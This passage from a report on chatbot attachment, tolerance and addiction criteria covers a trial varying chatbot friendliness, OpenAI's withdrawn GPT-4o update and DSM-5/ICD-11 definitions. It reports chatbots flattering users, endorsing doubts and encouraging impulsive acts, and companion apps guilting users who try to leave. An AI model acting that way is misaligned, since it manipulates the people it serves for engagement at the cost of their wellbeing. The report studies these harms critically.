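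However, the dial affected the model's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and agree with them, as well as its warmth. The sycophancy score rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to agreement.

### The early lead shrinks

After every conversation, people rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was from 0 to 100. In the first session, the friendlier models (λ above 0) were rated 11 points more engaging than the colder ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

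Only about half of this change came from the friendlier models losing appeal. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the colder models rose by slightly more. The fall looks like habituation, and the rise resembles the mere-exposure effect. If people had simply grown tired of the study, the colder models should have lost appeal too.

The table compares the friendlier and colder models on several 100-point scales.

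| Measure | Friendlier models' lead | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points on average | Lead shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (easily due to chance) | No clear change in the lead |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 on average | Fell for both, faster with friendlier models |
| Sadness at parting | 6.0 on average | Rose for both, faster with friendlier models |
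| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 on average | No clear change after the first week |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 at the end | Asked only at the start and end |

Topic had a similar effect to friendliness. Conversations about people's own lives were at first 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates, but had no clear advantage over the month as a whole.

### Sadness at parting

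Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. Kirk and colleagues treated this as their main sign of wanting. Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot altogether. The rise may therefore mostly reflect sadness about losing the chatbot, rather than a desire for it that grew each week.

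The trial also couldn't show whether participants would choose to use the chatbot more often, because their schedule and wage were fixed. Each week they were asked whether they wished they could talk to the chatbot between sessions, which came closer to measuring wanting. The researchers combined this question with one about acting on the chatbot's advice, and the friendlier models scored 2.7 points higher on the two together.

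At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or leave at once. 44% said goodbye, although it took time and earned them no extra pay. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked with the chatbot in only one session, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. There was no clear overall difference in goodbyes between the friendlier and colder models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other models.

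The evidence about future companionship is stronger because it compares people within the same randomized trial and adjusts for their initial answers, but it measures what they expected to do, not what they did. The word "attachment" calls for similar caution. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which concluded that these bonds can matter a great deal to people but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment.

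Growing attachment would be less worrying if the chatbot had been doing people good. The friendlier models put people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit also shrank. After four weeks, friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD) or on loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD). People who discussed their own lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 SD. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the personal conversations may have displaced something more useful rather than done direct harm.

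### The 23% who wanted more and liked less

Kirk and colleagues estimated separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant, because averages may not show when the two moved in opposite directions in the same person. They used ratings of engagingness and likeability to measure liking, and sadness at parting to measure wanting.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
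| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0% as showing signs of dependency. That figure includes people at every friendliness setting and counts any fall in liking combined with any rise in wanting, however small. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two had been unrelated. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

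Friendliness made the worrying pattern somewhat more common. Kirk and colleagues report a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier model instead of a colder one. This 23 is unrelated to the 23% figure. The difference is 4.3 percentage points, or roughly 25% with the friendlier models against 21% with the colder ones. Most people who showed the pattern with a friendly chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

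The number was 11 for people who discussed their own lives with a friendlier model, a difference of about 9 points from people who debated policy with a colder one. Discussing one's own life with a friendlier model is closer to how people use companion chatbots. "Harm" is a strong word for either result, because the researchers counted a pattern in the ratings and did not diagnose anyone.

### Moderate friendliness works best

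Engagingness, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and were lower at the maximum of 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that gushes, or claims to have had a childhood, may put people off.

The peak resembles the bliss point for sugar and is evidence against simple escalation, but the peak could shift. If people develop tolerance to warmth, someone who likes a setting of 0.5 in the first week should prefer a higher one by the fourth.

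The results suggest that a system optimizing for liking would gradually make the chatbot less friendly, while one optimizing for attachment would make it more friendly. As a made-up example, suppose appeal equals 10λ − 10λ², where λ is the friendliness setting. Appeal then peaks at λ = 0.5. If the benefit of friendliness shrinks over the month, so that appeal becomes 6λ − 10λ², the peak moves down to 0.3. The equation that Kirk and colleagues fitted to their ratings works in much the same way. In their trial, the effect of friendliness on appeal did shrink, but its effect on sadness at parting grew, which would move that peak up. These shifts are inferred from the equation. Each participant had one setting throughout, so the trial did not test whether anyone's preferred setting changed.

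Developers may still have had room to increase friendliness. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that friendliness rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of 0.28, below the peak.

A supplier that has reached the peak can look for other ways to keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. For example, the chatbot might make the user feel guilty for leaving. These tactics increased engagement without requiring a warmer or more enjoyable conversation.

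### What immediate approval selects

After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the score reflects people's approval of a single reply or conversation, training favours whatever pleases people at first.

The trial suggests how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a developer is choosing between a friendly model and a plainer one that is more accurate, and users value the extra accuracy at 6 points of engagingness. The friendly model's warmth is worth 11 points in the first session but only 4 in the twentieth, so it would win if judged by the first session and lose if judged by the twentieth. If the models were equally accurate, the friendly one would win both times, so collecting ratings later would weaken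 the pressure towards friendliness but not remove it.

Later ratings would also miss the growth in attachment. Rewarding return visits instead could make matters worse, since visits mainly reflect wanting. In an earlier paper, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argued that AI is moving from one-off transactions to sustained relationships, which are hard to assess with ratings of single conversations.

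### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test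 for sycophancy and went ahead because of the good ratings. The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the older version.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode is a good example of training that favours immediate approval, but not of hedonic adaptation, because the problem became obvious over a weekend, probably too soon for many users to have tired of the flattery.

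Thumbs ratings were one measure of ChatGPT's success. Daily and weekly return rates had also become key measures, according to The Decoder's summary of an investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). A version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests. If return visits helped it win, the tests partly measured wanting.

Some users remained attached to GPT-4o long after the update was gone. They protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimates at about 100,000 people. The protesters wanted the same model back rather than a more intense one, so their protest is evidence of distress at a loss, not of tolerance.

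### What developers measure now

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of test conversations for emotional reliance, in which another model grades whether ChatGPT's replies encourage unhealthy dependence. It made such tests part of its safety review before releasing GPT-5.1 the following month. They can catch a chatbot that urges a user to drop their friends, but they can't detect a user who gradually becomes attached through hundreds of harmless conversations.

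The company has also estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder. That is about 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. A single count doesn't show whether those people's use is growing, or whether they were already unusually lonely when they started.

Measuring long-term effects requires following the same people over time. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) describes an OpenAI framework for doing this with students, to find out whether using ChatGPT improves or erodes what they learn. The framework is about learning, but the same approach could track enjoyment, attachment and loneliness.

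### A year of companionship

In a longer, independent study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

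People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company or personal advice four months later, and people who increased this use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. If both effects are real, they form a loop in which the product strengthens the need it relieves, much like withdrawal. But the second effect appeared only on a single question about isolation, and chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory, and because nobody assigned people to use chatbots, something else may have caused both the isolation and the use.

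At each survey, between 26% and 30% of people reported using chatbots socially, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. A loop of this kind should make average use climb. However, a minority could still have escalated their use while others lost interest.

In both the surveys and the four-week trial, enjoyment of a conversation was a poor guide to lasting benefit. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes other research by Dunn, which found that people feel more connected just after talking with a chatbot. But when she and her colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student or write in a journal, interacting with another student reduced loneliness most, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did.

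### Do users escalate?

The best place to look for escalation is among people who already use companion chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of those 439 (108 people) had stopped using it.

The people who used the chatbots most intensively at the start tended to be among the most intensive users a year later. This is evidence that habits persisted, but not that they grew, since the ranking could stay the same even if everyone cut back. One hint of growth is that, among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described them as some form of company rose from 173 to 217. But that comparison leaves out everyone who quit. Heavy users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the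 study lost many of the people whose escalation would be easiest to see.

More intensive use was associated with lower well-being, and Zhang and colleagues found that spending less time with other people accounted for most of the link. However, they measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and then turned to chatbots.

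Taking the chatbot away is a better test of causation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly and increased time spent with other people. Participants were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. If most users depended on ChatGPT for company, we would expect the opposite. But 84% of participants used it mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the result may not apply to people who treat a chatbot as a partner.

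Companion chatbots may not be especially habit-forming either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a randomized study that compared an AI companion with word games. Four weeks after the study ended, the games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

None of these studies tested a system that adjusts itself to please a particular person. The closest was the memory condition in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations. People noticed that it remembered them but found it no more engaging or likeable. However, remembering a user's job or worries is different from learning which tone raises that user's ratings and using more of it.

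To test for escalation directly, researchers could let people choose the chatbot's friendliness setting before each conversation for several months, as Stein and Ray let rats control their own current. For a second group, a program could adjust the setting to maximize each person's ratings, and for a third, to maximize return visits. If people develop tolerance to warmth, the settings in the first two groups should become steadily friendlier. If only wanting grows, the third group's settings should move further than the others'.

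## The cases compared: which of them meet criteria for addiction

Psychiatrists have no official diagnosis called addiction. According to Gordon and colleagues, the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, offers the word only as a possible description of severe substance use disorders. Anyone judging whether a heavy eater or a chatbot user is addicted has to use criteria that doctors wrote for drugs or gambling, and the answer depends partly on which criteria they choose.

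### The criteria in the two manuals

The DSM-5 lists 11 criteria for a substance use disorder, which Ohio State University's *Module 2*, part of an online textbook, sorts into four groups:

- Impaired control: taking more than intended or for longer, failing to cut down, spending a lot of time on the substance, and craving it.
- Social problems: failing to meet obligations at work, school or home, continuing despite trouble in relationships, and giving up important activities.
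- Risky use: taking the substance repeatedly in dangerous situations, and continuing despite knowing that it probably causes or worsens a health problem.
- Effects of the drug on the body: tolerance and withdrawal.

Two criteria within 12 months are enough for a diagnosis. Two or three make the disorder mild, four or five moderate, and six or more severe, so a person can have a severe disorder without tolerance or withdrawal. The committee that wrote the list found no natural cut-off between people with and without a disorder. It chose two mainly to keep the number of diagnoses close to that under the previous edition.

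The committee also considered making the amount a person uses a symptom, but decided against it. A rising dose therefore counts only if it comes with a listed symptom, such as a failed attempt to cut down or a need for more of the drug to get the same effect. Patients who take opioids exactly as prescribed may develop both tolerance and withdrawal, and the committee advised doctors not to diagnose a disorder on those grounds alone.

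Gambling disorder has its own list of nine signs, and a diagnosis requires at least four within 12 months, along with significant distress or impairment. *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria* describes tolerance as needing to gamble "with increasing amounts of money in order to achieve the desired excitement". The other signs are restlessness or irritability when cutting down, repeated failures to stop, preoccupation with gambling, gambling to escape distress, chasing losses, lying about gambling, risking a relationship or job, and relying on others for money. Because a diagnosis requires only four of the nine signs, two people can both have the disorder and have no signs in common.

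The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, instead defines gambling disorder by impaired control over gambling, increasing priority given to gambling over other parts of life, and continuation or escalation despite harm. The pattern must also cause significant distress or impairment and normally last at least 12 months, though CISMeF's *Gambling disorder* notes that doctors can accept a shorter period if the symptoms are severe. The definition of gaming disorder is almost the same, with video games in place of gambling.

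Neither definition requires tolerance. Billieux, Fineberg and colleagues, in *Disorders Due to Addictive Behaviours and Impulse Control Disorders*, list rising stakes only as an additional feature that some gamblers show. They add that playing a lot, even every day, is not gaming disorder unless the core features are present. The ICD-11 has a separate category, hazardous gambling, for people whose gambling puts their health at risk but who don't have the disorder.

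One ICD-11 exclusion affects the Parkinson's patients whom Robinson and Berridge cite in support of their theory. Billieux and colleagues say that doctors should not diagnose gambling disorder when a medicine that acts on dopamine receptors causes the behaviour, even though the urges and losses may be just as severe.

Both manuals were still in use in 2026. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes the DSM-5-TR, a 2022 revision, as psychiatry's current working manual. The American Psychiatric Association published proposals for a successor in January 2026. WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the new manual will be an online document that is easier to update, and that the association has set no firm date for it. The ICD-11 took effect in January 2022, and WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries at various stages of adopting it.

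### Tango, nose sprays and the components model

The psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed a test for addiction that could apply to any behaviour. *Addiction spectrum disorder* lists the six components of his model: salience (the activity dominates a person's life), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with other people or activities, and relapse.

The model isn't limited to particular activities. *Does nose spray addiction exist?* found that its components fit people who overuse decongestant sprays, which can leave the nose more blocked once they wear off. These people are presumably seeking relief rather than pleasure, so the model can detect compulsion when liking plays little part.

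Criteria borrowed from drug addiction can also classify many enthusiasts as addicted. In *Argentine tango*, Targhetta, Nalpas and Perney (2013) surveyed 1,129 dancers who subscribed to an online tango magazine. By the drug-dependence criteria in the DSM-IV, the manual's previous edition, 45.1% were dependent on tango, compared with 6.9% by the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman's criteria. A fifth of the dancers reported physical symptoms of withdrawal. Subscribers who answer a survey about tango are probably unusually keen, but that can't explain why the two sets of criteria gave such different results for the same dancers.

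In 2017 Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, Joël Billieux and colleagues argued that research of this kind was turning common behaviour into illness. They proposed reserving the term "behavioural addiction" for behaviour that causes significant and lasting distress or impairment. They would also exclude a behaviour if another disorder, such as depression, explains it better; if the harm results from a willing choice, as in high-level sport; if the person is intensely involved for a long time without significant impairment or distress; or if the behaviour is a way of coping.

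In *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, Griffiths (2017) replied that very few drug users would count as addicted under these exclusions. People take their first drinks willingly, many drink to cope, and many people with alcohol problems have another disorder. He also argued that his model does not classify enthusiasts as addicts, because it requires all six components and very few people have them all. In his view, the inflated figures come from questionnaires that are based on the model but use a lower threshold.

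In *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* (2017), Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They narrowed the last exclusion to temporary coping that is an expected response to common stresses or losses. But they kept the exclusion for willing choices, arguing that a person who has lost control is no longer choosing willingly.

Griffiths and his opponents agree that the key issue is sustained harm, distress and impairment, and that a hobby can become a disorder. They disagree mainly about whether similarity to drug addiction helps to identify who is ill.

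Long-term evidence could help settle this, but there is little of it. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study in which people's excessive involvement in an activity was often temporary. That is a reason not to diagnose someone from a single questionnaire, but a temporary problem can still be real, because recognized disorders often pass too. Billieux and colleagues report that about 80% of people with gambling disorder have periods of a year or more without it, even without formal treatment.

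### Why doing more is weak evidence of tolerance

Drexel University's *Substance-Related Disorders* lists two forms of drug tolerance: needing much more of the substance for the desired effect, or getting much less effect from the same amount. The second form is fairly easy to test, since an experimenter can give the same dose again, but a fixed dose of a behaviour is much harder to define.

The DSM-5 includes internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study and requires five of nine signs. *Gaming Disorder* describes the sign for tolerance as needing to play for longer and longer to feel satisfied. Suppose a woman goes from one hour of chess a day to four over a year. An hour may no longer satisfy her, or she may have become good enough to enjoy longer games, got into the habit of playing after dinner, or made friends at a chess club. The increase in hours alone doesn't distinguish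 between these explanations. Asking whether one hour still pleases her as much as it used to would help, but the comparison would be inexact because her skill and her opponents have changed.

*Open definition 2.0* therefore questions whether tolerance and withdrawal are useful concepts for behaviours. It argues that researchers can find both in gamblers and gamers if they count any wish to do more of something as tolerance and any reluctance to give it up as withdrawal. This criticism is fair to questionnaires that measure only time spent, but less fair to the DSM-5 criterion for gambling, which links larger bets to excitement. Even so, gamblers may not know whether they raise their stakes for excitement or to win back losses.

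Griffiths warned that removing tolerance and withdrawal might lead researchers to label more leisure activities as addictions. The ICD-11 left both out of its definition of gaming disorder, but one early comparison found that it identified fewer people than the DSM-5. In *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder*, 32.4% of a sample of high-risk Korean adolescents met the DSM-5 criteria for problem gaming, but only 6.4% met the ICD-11 criteria. The ICD-11 requires all of its core features, while the DSM-5 accepts any five signs. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* attributes the ICD-11's higher threshold mainly to its greater emphasis on impairment. The lower count isn't necessarily more accurate, since a strict definition may miss people who need help, but it shows that a definition can omit tolerance and still exclude most keen players.

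### The cases side by side

In the table, "shown" means that people or animals in at least one study clearly had the feature. "Disputed" means that the findings conflict, allow another explanation or mostly count against the feature being present. "Untested" means that the studies described in earlier sections did not measure the feature directly.

| Case | Liking fades | Wanting rises | Dose rises | Novelty or rest restores the response | Control is lost | Harm follows |
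|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life events | Disputed: satisfaction fades after weddings but lasts after lottery wins | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Repeated meals | Shown: falls within minutes for the food just eaten | Disputed: people eat less of the same food | Disputed: intake rises with variety, not repetition | Shown: most foods regain their appeal | Untested | Disputed: variety has an unclear effect on weight |
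| Brain stimulation | Disputed: reward lasts for months in short bursts but fades in long ones | Untested | Disputed: rats kept the current steady for hours | Shown: a pause restores the response | Shown: one patient pressed for whole days | Shown: she neglected her family and hygiene |
| Addictive drugs | Disputed: rats' reward thresholds rise, but drinkers' liking stayed high | Shown: rats work harder for cocaine | Shown: rats with long access take more | Disputed: breaks can strengthen wanting | Shown: in a minority of users | Shown: in people who become addicted |
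| Slot machines | Untested | Disputed: near misses raise urges more than play | Disputed: chasing losses can also raise bets | Untested | Shown: in a small minority of gamblers | Shown: in the same minority |
| Ultra-processed food | Disputed: thresholds rose in obese rats | Disputed: rose in obese women, fell in others | Disputed: intake was high at first and then fell | Disputed: shown for salt, untested for most foods | Disputed: strict dieting could explain failures to cut down | Shown: weight gain within two weeks |
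| Companion chatbots | Shown: friendlier models lost some appeal | Disputed: sadness at parting rose mostly in the last week | Disputed: average social use stayed flat for a year | Untested | Untested | Disputed: surveys and experiments conflict |

Only drugs and gambling have a recognized diagnosis that applies directly, and most people who use drugs or gamble never meet its criteria. The gambling entries for control and harm cover all kinds of gambling, not just slot machines.

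The woman who stimulated her own thalamus shows that compulsion can occur without tolerance. Neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11 has a diagnosis for electrical stimulation. If the current counted as a substance, she would meet at least three of the 11 DSM-5 criteria, because she spent whole days on it, gave up much of her family life and carried on despite an irregular heartbeat. She also fits the ICD-11's three features, since the current took priority over almost everything else for two years. Her high setting doesn't establish tolerance, because she may have liked that setting best from the start.

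Food is the hardest case to judge. Gordon and colleagues report that overeating was considered for the DSM-5's behavioural disorders but left out for lack of evidence. In their review of 52 studies, 12 supported impaired control over food and only one supported risky use. They also cite an earlier review that found direct evidence for four of the 11 drug criteria and called the other seven plausible. Four would be enough for a moderate disorder if one person had them all, but that review pooled evidence from different groups of people, so it doesn't show that any one person did.

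The available studies can't show whether chatbot use meets the criteria for addiction. Kirk and colleagues found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, but neither manual includes this pattern. Their participants followed a fixed schedule, so nobody could use the chatbot more than intended or fail to cut down. The trial also lasted four weeks, far less than the 12 months that the ICD-11 normally requires. Some heavy users outside the trial may well meet the ICD-11's three features, but identifying them would take clinical interviews rather than ratings of conversations.

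### Fading pleasure is a poor guide to addiction

Liking fades most clearly for a food that someone has just eaten, and people respond by eating less of it. But there is little evidence that liking faded in the patient who lost control most completely. Boredom can protect people by giving them a reason to stop, and a product that never becomes boring removes that reason. This helps explain why neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11 has a criterion for reduced enjoyment of the substance or activity. Tolerance comes closest, but it is optional in the DSM-5 and absent from the core definitions in the ICD-11.

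Escalation can also happen without addiction. The organizer of a firework display puts the biggest rockets at the end because a small one would disappoint after a large one. Rising schedules did best in the simple model of adaptation for the same reason. The audience goes home when the display ends, and nobody neglects a job or tries and fails to stop watching. Someone who switches to a slightly better restaurant every year is also escalating and may have become harder to please, but they have a disorder only if the spending gets out of control and does harm.

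*Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* reports that researchers similarly warn against calling a behaviour an addiction based only on its amount or frequency. An optimizer's usage records contain little besides amount and frequency. They can show that a customer has gone from one hour a day to five, but not whether the customer tried to stop at two or what the other three hours replaced.

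### Escalation in the person and in the product

A person's use escalates when they take more of something, or need a stronger version, while the range on offer stays the same. Products can also escalate, with each new version stronger, faster or more frequent than the last, whether or not anyone's response has changed. Faster slot machines, the growing share of hyperpalatable foods and friendlier chatbots are changes in products, which don't prove that any customer developed tolerance.

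Comparing old and new versions could help separate tolerance from improvements in the product. Suppose newcomers and experienced players rate an old slot machine and a new one out of 100. If both groups give the old machine 50 and the new one 60, the new machine is simply more enjoyable. But if newcomers give the machines 60 and 70 while experienced players give them 40 and 60, the experienced players need the new machine to get as much pleasure as newcomers get from the old one, which would suggest tolerance. The test would probably underestimate tolerance, because the players who tired of the machines most will have quit.

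The British speed limit on online slots was a rougher test. Average stakes did not rise when the games slowed down, so the earlier speeds seem to have come more from changes to the product than from the average player's need for them.

Each kind of escalation can cause the other, as in Schüll's account of regular players who got used to each new machine and then sought out a faster one. Someone who starts later, on a 20-line machine, gets the more intense product without ever having escalated from a single line. Treatment can help a person whose use has escalated, but it doesn't change the machine the next customer will use. A speed limit changes the machine, but may do little for someone who already gambles compulsively and can switch to another game.

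### Can an optimizer be addicted?

A program could make a chatbot more flattering every month because flattery brings people back, and continue even as they become lonelier. This resembles the ICD-11's third feature, continuation or escalation despite harm, but the harm falls on the users, and the ICD-11 requires distress or impairment in the one who has the disorder.

The program doesn't meet the criterion of impaired control either. A person with gambling disorder tries to stop and fails, whereas the program does what its developers set it to do. If they replace return visits with another target, it will optimize for that instead, with no craving for return visits. In this case only the users could be addicted, and changing the program's target would not cure them, just as withdrawing the sycophantic update did not end some users' attachment to GPT-4o.

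A firm is a closer match because the people who run it can have conflicting aims. A casino's managers may sincerely want fewer problem gamblers but depend on them for much of their revenue, as Ontario's government-run gambling apparently did. They put off cutting back because they may lose customers to a competitor if they do it alone. The delay resembles a failed attempt to quit, and the lost revenue resembles withdrawal. By Becker and Murphy's economic definition, the firm could count as potentially addicted if making its machines more intense this year leads it to make them more intense again next year. But that definition doesn't require craving or suffering, and the managers have an ordinary financial reason to continue.

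An optimizer could develop something like tolerance if its reward depended on what it had come to expect. Some of the agents Dubey and colleagues simulated worked this way, so a success earned less reward once it became routine. Tolerance alone would not make such a program addicted, just as a patient who takes opioids as prescribed can develop tolerance without being addicted.
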